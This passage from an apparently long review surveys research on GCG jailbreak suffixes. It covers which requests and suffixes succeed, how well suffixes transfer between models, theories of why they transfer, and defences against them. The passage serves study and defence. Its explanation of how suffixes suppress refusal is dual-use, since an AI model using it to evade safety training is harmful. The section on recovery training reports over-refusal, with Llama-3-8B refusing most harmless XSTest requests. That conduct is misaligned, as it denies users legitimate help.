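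A simple threshold could produce all three patterns. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's component along the refusal direction is above 2. A suffix that lowers this component by 3 fails on the request it was made for if that request starts at 6, because 3 is still above the threshold. It works on another request that starts at 4. A request that starts at 2.5 is vulnerable to almost any suffix, and a suffix that lowers the component by 5 works on almost any request. To test this, researchers need to measure where each request starts and how far each suffix moves it.

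### Four possible predictors

Ball and colleagues defined four quantities that might predict success. Let aᵢ be the activation at the end of the prompt when it contains only request i, aᵢⱼ the activation at the end when suffix j follows the request, and r the refusal direction.

Semantic similarity measures how alike two requests are, the one the suffix was made for (p) and the one it is tried on (q):

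similarity = cos(E(p), E(q))

Here E turns a request into a vector. Ball and colleagues did this both with the model's own activations and with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly a request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix:

cᵢ = aᵢ · r

Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces this:

pushᵢⱼ = aᵢ · r − aᵢⱼ · r

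Orthogonal shift is the size of the change in every other direction. If a⊥ is what remains of a vector after removing its part along r, then

shiftᵢⱼ = | a⊥ᵢⱼ − a⊥ᵢ |

Suppose r = (1, 0), a request's activation is (3, 2), and a suffix moves it to (1, 6). The refusal connectivity is 3, the push is 2, and the orthogonal shift is 4. Subtracting the push from the connectivity gives 1, which is the activation's component along r after the suffix is added.

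A researcher can calculate a request's connectivity before trying any suffix, but measuring push and orthogonal shift requires running the model on each pair of request and suffix.

### How the regression works

To see how much each quantity matters when the others stay the same, Ball and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression. It works with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The regression fits this equation:

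log(odds) = β₀ + β₁·connectivity + β₂·push + β₃·shift + (products of these predictors, two at a time) + (adjustments for the request, the source request and the suffix)

Ball and colleagues first rescaled each predictor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each coefficient therefore gives the change in the log-odds when its predictor rises one standard deviation above its mean and the others stay at their means.

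The "mixed effects" are adjustments that allow each request, each source request and each suffix to have its own general level of success. They are needed because each request appears in 9,900 pairs and each suffix in 99, so the pairs aren't independent. If a request is easy to jailbreak for some unmeasured reason, an ordinary regression would treat its 9,900 pairs as separate evidence.

In Qwen, β₀ is −3.51, so a pair with every predictor at its mean has odds of success of about 0.03, or a 2.9% chance. The coefficient for push is 3.05, so increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies those odds by e^3.05, or about 21, and raises the chance of success to about 39%.

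### Similar requests

Ball and colleagues found little sign that a suffix works best on requests about the same subject as the one it was made for. It should do so if it exploited something about that subject, for example by making the model overlook talk of weapons. Semantic similarity between requests, taken alone, accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success in any of the models (marginal R² ≤ 0.048).

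Adding similarity to the other three predictors hardly improved the fit either. Marginal R² rose most in Llama 2, from 0.592 to 0.608. One standard deviation more similarity still raised the odds in Llama 2 by a factor of about 1.9, so the subject may have some influence there. In Vicuna, the effect was close to zero and slightly negative.

*AnchorRep* found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, which tested 15 suffixes on 29 other requests to Mistral-7B. The category of the new request seemed to matter more than that of the original one. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked in 48% of tests on other cybercrime requests, but in 79% of tests on a category of other illegal acts. Across all the categories that suffixes were made for, they worked in 54% to 79% of tests on other illegal acts and in 21% to 48% of tests on chemical and biological weapons. The individual percentages are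 rough because the 435 tests covered 30 combinations of categories. Suffixes that fitted their own request less closely also tended to work on more of the others, which suggests that GCG can overfit to a single request.

In the same paper, the success rate on other requests varied greatly between models, from above 50% on Mistral to 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B and below 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. *AnchorRep* concludes that suffixes work across requests because of insufficient safety training. Vicuna's low rate is hard to explain this way, since GCG succeeded 86% of the time when it attacked Vicuna directly, and Zou and colleagues found a single suffix that worked on 98% of held-out requests to the same model. The 15 suffixes came from five source models, so Vicuna's low rate may be mostly due to suffixes transferring poorly between models.

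### Push, connectivity and orthogonal shift

The table gives the coefficients from Ball and colleagues' joint regression, without semantic similarity. Conditional R² is the share of variation the regression explains when it includes the adjustments for individual requests and suffixes.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
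| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Intercept (β₀) | −3.51 | −4.93 | −7.46 | −6.56 |
| Marginal R² | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |
| Conditional R² | 0.837 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.661 |

With so many pairs, even small effects can be statistically significant, so effect sizes are more informative than significance. Push has the largest coefficient in three of the four models, and refusal connectivity has the largest in Vicuna. The signs of both coefficients fit the threshold idea, in which a request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a larger push.

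A large coefficient can correspond to a small change in the chance of success. In Llama 2, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 37, but raises a typical pair's chance only from about 0.06% to 2%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 3 and raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%.

Vicuna's coefficient for connectivity means that a request one standard deviation above the mean has less than a hundredth of the odds of a typical one. This may not measure how strongly connectivity protects a request. Connectivity varied most widely in Vicuna, so a standard deviation may be a bigger step there than in the other models. Vicuna also answers some JailbreakBench requests without any suffix, and the total of 990,000 pairs implies that the regression included them. The coefficient may therefore partly reflect the difference between requests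 that Vicuna would have answered anyway and those it normally refuses. Since connectivity is the same in every pair that involves a given request, the evidence about it comes from 100 requests, however many suffixes Ball and colleagues tried. In Llama 3.2, connectivity's effect wasn't statistically significant.

Connectivity and push are more informative when considered together. In the October 2025 version, which had only one suffix per request for Vicuna and used an ordinary logistic regression, the coefficient for push in Vicuna was −0.05 alone and 1.12 with the other predictors included. The coefficient for connectivity in Qwen went from −0.12 to −1.43. A likely reason is that suffixes can push a request down further when it starts higher, which can hide the effect of each predictor when the other is left out. Suppose the threshold is 2 again. One request starts at 6, and a push of 3.5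 leaves it at 2.5, so the model still refuses. Another starts at 3, and a push of only 1.5 brings it below the threshold, so the model complies.

Orthogonal shift is a much less reliable predictor. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to cause a larger shift in all four models. In the 2025 version, the shift's coefficient in the joint regression was also positive for all four, but in the revised regression it is positive for Qwen and Llama 3.2 and negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Perhaps more effective suffixes change activations more in every direction, so the shift adds little to a prediction that already uses push.

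Even within Qwen, whether a larger orthogonal shift raises or lowers the odds depends on the other predictors. At average push, it raises them slightly (0.29). But the coefficient for the product of push and orthogonal shift is −0.91, so when push is one standard deviation above average, a larger shift lowers the odds (0.29 − 0.91 = −0.62). Ball and colleagues warn against reading too much into the signs of these products. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the size of the orthogonal shift matters less than its direction, which this measure doesn't record.

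In Llama 3.2, the three predictors explain 19% of the variation (R² = 0.19), and adding adjustments for particular requests and suffixes raises this to 66%. So some requests in that model are easier to jailbreak than others, and some suffixes are more potent, for reasons the predictors don't capture. The regression includes no measure of attention, so it can't show whether the push comes from the hijacking that also predicts how universal a suffix is.

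### Whether the push causes the success

Push may predict success so well partly because it nearly measures success itself. Ball and colleagues measure it at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. By then, a model that is about to comply will usually have a weak refusal signal, whatever the cause. The earlier experiments on removing the refusal direction show that weakening the signal can cause compliance, but they don't explain why one suffix weakens it on 60 requests and another on only two.

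Connectivity is less open to this objection because it describes the request before any suffix is added. To test whether changing connectivity affects suffix success, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna write ten rewordings of each request. If higher connectivity makes a request more resistant to suffixes, rewordings that raise it should make suffixes less successful. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in suffix success was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Both correlations are statistically significant and in the expected direction, but they account for only about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. The rewordings could also present the request as hypothetical, a common jailbreak technique that might affect the answer independently of connectivity.

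Ball and colleagues changed the search so that it also rewarded either push or orthogonal shift. In Llama 3.2, where the base success rate was about 1.4%, a weak reward gave small gains and a strong one made the suffixes worse. They tried six strengths for each reward, and the best of six tends to look good partly by chance. Changing the objective also leads the search to entirely different suffixes, so the extra push may not be what made them more successful.

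A more direct test would keep the same suffix and restore the component it removed along the refusal direction. If push explains the success, refusals should return, most reliably for the suffixes with the largest push. The *Representation Engineering* experiment on Vicuna came close to this test. It added a harmfulness vector and recovered most of the refusals, but it didn't compare suffixes that work on many requests with suffixes that work on few.

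In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of evidence by comparing models on the same prompts. They took three 1-billion-parameter models, pretrained separately on the same data, and gave each the same safety training four times with different random seeds. Because both models in a comparison receive identical text, differences in subject or wording can't explain why one refuses and the other doesn't.

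The model whose activation had the larger component along its own refusal direction tended to refuse more often. The correlation was 0.36 when Chang and colleagues measured every model at the same layer and token. They had decided in advance that a correlation of this size would mean the refusal direction "partly" accounts for the differences in how often the models refuse. The correlation fell to 0.10 when they measured each model where its own refusal direction worked best, possibly because this meant comparing different token positions.

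Chang and colleagues measured activations on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks from public benchmarks, with the jailbreak included. Their measure therefore corresponds to connectivity minus push, the part of the signal that remains after the attack. The result supports the idea that this remainder matters when the same prompt is given to different models, but even the higher correlation leaves most of the differences unexplained.

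### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but hardly back

Ball and colleagues also exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 sometimes worked on Qwen, but those made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2.

In the direction where transfer worked, suffixes from another model seemed to succeed on Qwen under similar conditions to those made on Qwen itself. The coefficients were 1.34 for push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. The coefficient for push was smaller than it had been within Qwen, which suggests a weaker relationship with success.

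In the other direction, no predictor had a statistically significant effect, which Ball and colleagues attribute to the very low number of successes. The intercept was −23.25, which implies that a typical pair succeeds less than once in ten billion attempts. 9,900 pairs are too few to estimate such a low rate, so we can't tell from the regression whether the same predictors matter in this direction.

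They describe the asymmetry as suffixes from a better-aligned model transferring more easily to a less aligned one. That could mean a search against a more resistant model finds stronger suffixes. But when each model was attacked with its own suffixes, Qwen was also much easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.2, and an easier target would produce the same asymmetry even if the two sets of suffixes were equally strong. Researchers would need to test both sets on a third model to separate these explanations.

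## Why a jailbreak made for one model works on another

When Ball and colleagues exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, transfer worked in one direction and almost never in the other. Results from 2023 had made transfer look much more dependable, because the same few suffixes worked on several open and commercial chatbots. It helps to know how common transfer is before trying to explain it, because a weakness that nearly all models share would need a different explanation from one that only certain pairs share.

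### How reliable transfer between models is

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this transfer on 13 open models. They ran GCG on three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each set they made three suffixes and tried them on other models with the same 25 requests used in the search, so any failure came from the change of model and not from unfamiliar requests. They measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the success rate of the requests without it, counting any decrease as zero.

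The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes made using only Vicuna had some success on Guanaco-7B. Six of the 13 models had been trained for safety with preference optimisation (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families), and transfer to these was especially poor. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B was also poor in some cases, although it had no such training.

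These results are compatible with the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues reported results for the better of two suffixes, or counted a success if any of four attempts worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes. An average is a better guide to what a single search will produce.

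Searching on the resistant models themselves did not solve this problem when Meade and colleagues tried it. None of their nine combinations of preference-optimised source models gave suffixes that transferred consistently, even between the two sizes of Llama 2. Often the suffixes had little effect on the models used to find them. Those optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points, and when the search used both sizes of Llama 2, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either.

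Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for such models, not that none exist. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each search, as Zou and colleagues had. But Zou and colleagues had noticed that transfer to commercial models got worse late in the search, so stopping earlier might have given better results in both studies.

Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much easier to attack. GCG found suffixes for them in fewer steps, and suffixes made for other models transferred to them more easily. Meade and colleagues made one of these models by training the Llama-2-7B base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five benchmarks, this copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of direct requests, while the original gave none. A model can apparently learn to refuse direct requests from another model's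 answers without also learning its resistance to suffixes.

The fairest comparisons in the study are between Llama-2-7B-Chat and models with the same base, because most of the other models come from different developers and may differ in much more than training method. Besides the copy, Meade and colleagues made another model from this base by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions and a few hundred safety examples. But Meta's safety training was far more extensive than either round of fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't prove that preference optimisation itself provides the resistance.

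### Jailbreak strength and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which jailbreaks transfer and between which models. They took 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Only two of the strategies, accounting for 626 prompts, use GCG suffixes, and both suffixes are ready-made. Most of the rest are readable or encoded text, such as role-play, persuasion and requests in Base64.

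Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score, and its success is its highest score. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model gave at least one answer that scored 0 and another that scored 1, so a study that samples one answer per prompt can easily miss a jailbreak that works.

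To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They recorded each model's activation at the last token, four-fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other instructions with the closest activations. The similarity of the two models depends on how many of these neighbours they share:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

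For example, a comparison might cover four instructions, A to D, and count only the nearest neighbour of each. In the first model, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, C's is D and D's is C. The second model has the same links, except that C's nearest neighbour is B. Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so their similarity is 0.6.

This measure doesn't depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. Rotating all the activations together would change their values but not which ones are neighbours. Using harmless instructions also keeps the measure largely separate from refusal, so two models won't count as similar merely because they refuse the same things.

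The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. Suppose four jailbreaks have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on the source, and only the first and third work on the target. The success is stronger in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

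Pairs of highly similar models never had a low AUROC, while dissimilar pairs had both high and low ones. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient, but not necessary, for a jailbreak's strength on the source model to be informative about transfer. Similarity and AUROC were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, so it can be high even if a well-defended target resists nearly every jailbreak. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.

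The 20 models also give only 190 distinct values, not 380, because Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relationship among large models is based on 15 pairs. Three of those six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and models from one family tend to share training data and safety training, either of which could produce both similar activations and similar weaknesses.

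How well a suffix works on the model it was made for helps explain why suffixes failed to transfer even within the Llama 2 family in Meade and colleagues' tests. Two sizes of one model are probably quite similar, but there is little reason to expect a suffix that barely works on one to work on the other. Angell and colleagues didn't test Llama 2, though, and their set included so few GCG suffixes that their results may describe readable jailbreaks better than optimised strings.

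### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between models directly, because a correlation between similarity and transfer can't show which causes the other. They used distillation, training student models to imitate the answers of a teacher model, which was also the target of the later attacks. The students were trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but not on its responses to harmful ones. For harmful requests, the students were trained on their own earlier refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

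| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

These changes are large given that few of the original pairs had a similarity above 0.5. In all three cases, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher after distillation than before, whatever threshold the researchers used for "strong". Suffixes newly optimised on the students with GCG also transferred to the teachers more often after distillation, so this result is more relevant to adversarial suffixes than the comparison of 20 models.

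Distillation within a family, such as from one Llama 3 model to a smaller one, hardly changed how similar the models were. Angell and colleagues suggest that these models were already about as similar as their capacity allowed, since developers often train them on the same data or distil the smaller ones from larger ones.

The experiment suggests that similarity causes transfer, but the transfer rate could also rise because training changes which jailbreaks count as strong on the student. For example, if ten are strong at first and four of them work on the teacher, the rate is 40%. If the extra refusal examples then make the student resist five of the weaker ones, all of which fail on the teacher, the rate rises to 80% although the two models have become no more alike. Training the same student on a different model's answers, then testing it against the original teacher, would help to rule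 this out.

The timing also fits imperfectly, because similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. That seems reasonable, but it means their measure captures only part of why two models share a weakness.

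They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations that models share, not only gaps in safety training. The distillation results suggest that a model trained to imitate another's harmless behaviour can also acquire some of its weaknesses. But a weakness may require both a shared representation and safety training that leaves it exposed, and Meade and colleagues' findings suggest that the safety training matters a great deal.

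### Why changes to the input transfer and internal changes often do not

Even if models share representations, most attacks on those representations don't transfer between them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change the input, as a suffix does, from attacks that change the activations directly. Its explanation begins with two networks that give the same output for every input but store their intermediate results differently.

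Suppose two networks represent an input with the same two numbers but store them in opposite orders. The first represents the input as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while the second represents it as (1, 3) and outputs the second number, so both output 3. If an attacker changes the input so that the first network's representation becomes (1, 1), the second network's representation also becomes (1, 1). Both networks then output 1, so the attack transfers. If the attacker instead adds (−2, 0) to each network's original activations, the first network's output falls to 1, but the second network's activations become (−1, 3) and it still outputs 3.

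In the general version, the second network's activations are a rotated or reflected copy of the first's. Let w be the vector with which the first network reads its output from its activations, and Q the rotation. The best attack on the first network pushes its activations along w, and the share of the effect that carries over to the second is

R = w·(Qw) / (w·w)

R is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2 / πH), where H is the number of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, like Llama-3 8B, the average size is 0.012, so about 1% of the effect remains on average, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

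Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea by training ten image classifiers of identical design with different random seeds. Changes to the pixels that made one classifier mislabel an image generally worked on the others too. Changes to the activations worked equally well on the classifier they were made for, but seldom on another. The exceptions were mostly changes at the first layer, perhaps because the networks haven't diverged much there.

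Gupta and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with soft prompts on language models. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that is placed before the request and doesn't have to correspond to real tokens. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on one model at a time, then tried them on other models that use vectors of the same length. The soft prompts hardly ever made the other models' answers more harmful, even when they had worked on the source model.

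This comparison is weaker than the one for images because the GCG figures come from the 2023 study, which used different models and a different measure. A search can also overfit far more easily with 80 freely adjustable vectors than with 20 tokens.

A further experiment shows that closely aligned representations allow soft prompts to transfer. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved the model at several stages of each run, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred between these models, often with no loss of effect. The cosine similarity between activations for the same text was above 0.9 for every pair, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

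They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a whole set of texts and, like the neighbour measure, ignores rotation. Some unrelated models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on CKA despite their low cosine similarity. These models seem to arrange the texts in much the same way but in different coordinates, as in the example of the two networks. This resolves the apparent conflict with Angell and colleagues. A suffix can exploit the shared arrangement because each model converts the tokens into its own coordinates, whereas a vector copied from one model to another stays in the first model's coordinates.

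The same idea may explain why altered images that jailbreak one model almost never work on another, a result reported in two earlier studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues. In many models that accept images, a small adapter network converts the image into vectors for the language model, and Gupta and colleagues found that different adapters produce very different vectors. An altered image therefore acts more like a change to the language model's activations than a change to its input.

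To check that text behaves differently, Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on pairs of models from a collection of 16 that accept images, then tried each suffix on the other 14 without any image. The same suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little difference. Some successful suffixes led to harmful answers that didn't resemble the "Sure" openings they were optimised for. The researchers take this as a sign that the suffixes override the model's instructions in a more general way.

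A suffix can transfer because it is part of the input, but that doesn't guarantee that it will. In the mathematical example, every attack on the input transfers because the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real models respond similarly to ordinary text because they were trained on similar data, but the argument doesn't explain why they would also respond similarly to a meaningless string that appeared in none of their training data.

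### Real features that people overlook

One answer is the theory by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which Zou and colleagues had cited, that attacks on image classifiers transfer because they exploit non-robust features. These are fragile but predictive patterns that separately trained classifiers share.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this theory by altering images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelling each image with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. But a new classifier trained only on these images did much better than chance on normal, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for recognising the real classes.

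For text, the corresponding claim would be that a suffix carries something models have learned to use in ordinary language. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) made an early version of this claim after studying optimised strings that made the small model GPT-2 produce racist text. In the model's representations, these strings lay closest to the text they were optimised to produce and to other sentences with similar meaning. The paper suggests that the model may treat such a string as meaningful hostile text instead of gibberish. If so, the string should transfer to any model that places it near the same meanings, but the paper left transfer between models as an open problem. GPT-2 also had no safety training, so the strings did not have to overcome refusals.

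*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) tested the idea on safety-trained models. It first extracted suffixes that capture features of harmless datasets, such as a particular answer structure, and found that some of them also act as jailbreaks. It then looked for meaningful features in suffixes made for jailbreaking. The first experiment is more informative because no one optimised those suffixes for harmful answers, so their effect can't come from a target such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Pushing a model strongly towards a certain kind of answer may be enough to prevent a refusal.

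The two experiments show that some effective suffixes contain features, but not that different models share these features. Neither experiment repeats the crucial step of the image study, in which a new model learns something true from adversarial examples alone. A direct test would take suffixes with an identifiable feature and check whether they transfer mainly to models that respond to that feature on harmless requests.

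### Interference between features

Another explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the problem that led researchers to sparse autoencoders. The concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that this must be common. Llama 3 8B, for instance, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to distinguish more than 128,000 vocabulary tokens.

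When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. If an activation x is the sum of features with values aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

vⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The first term is the feature's own value, and the sum is interference. In normal text, only a few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can look for an input that activates an unusual combination of features whose interference adds up.

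Suppose a model fits three features (harm, gardening and punctuation) into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. A harmful request gives the harm feature a value of 3. If a suffix gives each of the other two a value of 2, the reading for harm falls to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A later layer that refuses only when the reading is above 2 would now let the request through, even though the harm feature's value is still 3 and nothing in the suffix concerns harm.

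This account and the theory of Ilyas and colleagues differ on what an attack should contain. If attacks exploit non-robust features, the altered patterns should be real evidence for the answer the attacker wants. If they exploit interference, they should activate many features that are unrelated to that answer but whose directions overlap with the one that matters. Interference would more naturally explain why so many suffixes look like random words.

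*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on the link between superposition and robustness, using toy models and an image classifier. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but the experiments don't show that a suffix suppresses refusal in a chat model through interference.

Interference could explain transfer between models only if the same features overlap in different models. The models' coordinates could still differ by a rotation, because interference depends on the angles between feature directions, which a rotation preserves. The overlaps could plausibly match because two features that almost never occur together can share space with little harm to the model's performance, and models that learn from similar text will find many of the same pairs. But if the overlaps depend mostly on the random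 start of training, interference should produce weaknesses that differ from model to model. It would then better explain why many suffixes fail to transfer than why some succeed.

Researchers could test this by measuring which features a suffix activates in two models and how those features overlap with each model's refusal direction. Suffixes should transfer when the overlaps point the same way in both models and fail when they don't.

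### How the distillation conjecture has held up

Zou and colleagues proposed distilling other commercial models and attacking the copies to check whether Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers explained the transfer to GPT-3.5. Angell and colleagues ran a similar test with open models as teachers, and transfer improved in all three teacher-student pairs. This directly supports the idea that attacks transfer better from a model trained on the target's answers, although the test covered only three pairs and had no control for the choice of teacher. The result goes slightly beyond the conjecture about Vicuna, because the students learned only from harmless answers, whereas Vicuna's training conversations may have included ChatGPT's refusals.

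The claim about GPT-3.5 has some indirect support. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco rarely transferred to open models trained with preference optimisation. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also trained this way, was an exception. Vicuna's imitation of GPT-3.5 would explain the exception, but so would a weaker defence in GPT-3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two models' internal representations.

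Distillation can't fully explain transfer between models. In 2023 the suffixes also had some success on PaLM-2 and Claude 1. Angell and colleagues also found strong transfer between some dissimilar models, which suggests that transfer has other causes too.

Similarity between two models is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why suffixes passed from Llama 3.2 to Qwen but hardly ever back. The strength of the suffix and the resistance of the target must matter too. Meade and colleagues' distilled copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, learned the original's refusals almost perfectly but was still much easier to attack, so a suffix found on a distilled copy may exploit a weakness that the original doesn't share.

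## Defences that change how the model computes refusal

If suffixes work by diverting attention or suppressing the refusal direction, reversing that change should stop them. A defence based on one of these explanations is therefore also a test of it, but the defence can succeed for other reasons. GCG fits a suffix closely to one model, so many changes to that model might break the suffix without affecting the mechanism. To check for this, researchers can rerun the search on the defended model so that the attack can adapt, and compare the defence with a similar change that does not target the supposed mechanism.

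### Weakening the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate the information that attention brings to the template tokens, and they used this finding to build a defence called hijacking suppression. In every layer, each attention head copies a vector from each token of the user's message to each template token. The method ranks these vectors by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1. It needs no training, and it applies the same rule to every token in the message, so it can be used without detecting whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

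In the earlier example of dominance scores, the request contributed (1, 0), the suffix (3, 1) and everything else (0, 1). If the suffix's whole contribution fell within the top 1%, the method would shrink it to (0.3, 0.1). The total would then be (1.3, 1.1), so the suffix's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.17 and the request's would rise from 0.2 to 0.45.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 GCG prompts, roughly 60% of which worked on each model without the defence. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, and MMLU, a knowledge test. All figures are percentages, given before and after applying the defence.

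| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The defence removes most of the attack's success with few side effects, as the hijacking account predicts. But GCG produced these suffixes before the defence was in place, so the figures don't show whether it could find suffixes that work against a defended model. Optimised strings may also be more sensitive than ordinary text to any disturbance of attention, so weakening a random 1% of the vectors would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the strongest ones.

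The method shrinks the suffix's vectors after softmax has divided up the attention, so the request doesn't regain the attention it lost, and its contribution in that head stays the same. Refusals must therefore return for some other reason. The suffix may have been adding a signal that counteracts refusal, as the work on attention sinks suggests. Or the template tokens, with less of the suffix in them, may attend more to the request in later layers.

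### Training the model to stop partway

If safety training affects mainly the first few words of an answer, a model should become more robust once it learns to refuse later on. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested this with 256 "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Training makes the refusal more likely given everything before it:

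maximise log p(refusal | request, h₁, …, hₖ)

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with the model's own answers to harmless instructions to preserve its normal behaviour. After this training, the model differed from its base model much further into a harmful answer than it had before. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

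| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG on the 330 instructions used for prefilling | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varying the sampling settings, same instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The sharp fall in prefilling's success rate is unsurprising, because prefilling supplies exactly what the training examples contain. GCG's success rate also fell, even though no training example contained a suffix, which suggests that GCG relies partly on the model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. The model's AlpacaEval score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

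Coalson and Hong (2026) reported less favourable results for recovery training in a later comparison, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They tested it on five models, training their own versions where no official one existed. GCG's success rate fell from 58.0% to 3.5% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 40.0% to 23.5% on Gemma-2-9B and from 46.0% to 43.0% on Qwen2.5-14B.

They also found that recovery training made the model refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, a problem AlpacaEval is poorly suited to detect. On XSTest, which consists of such requests (for example, how to "kill" a computer process), the share that Llama-3-8B answered fell from 98% to 26%. Some of the added robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious, which would stop many jailbreaks without correcting the weakness the training was meant to address.

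### Redirecting harmful representations

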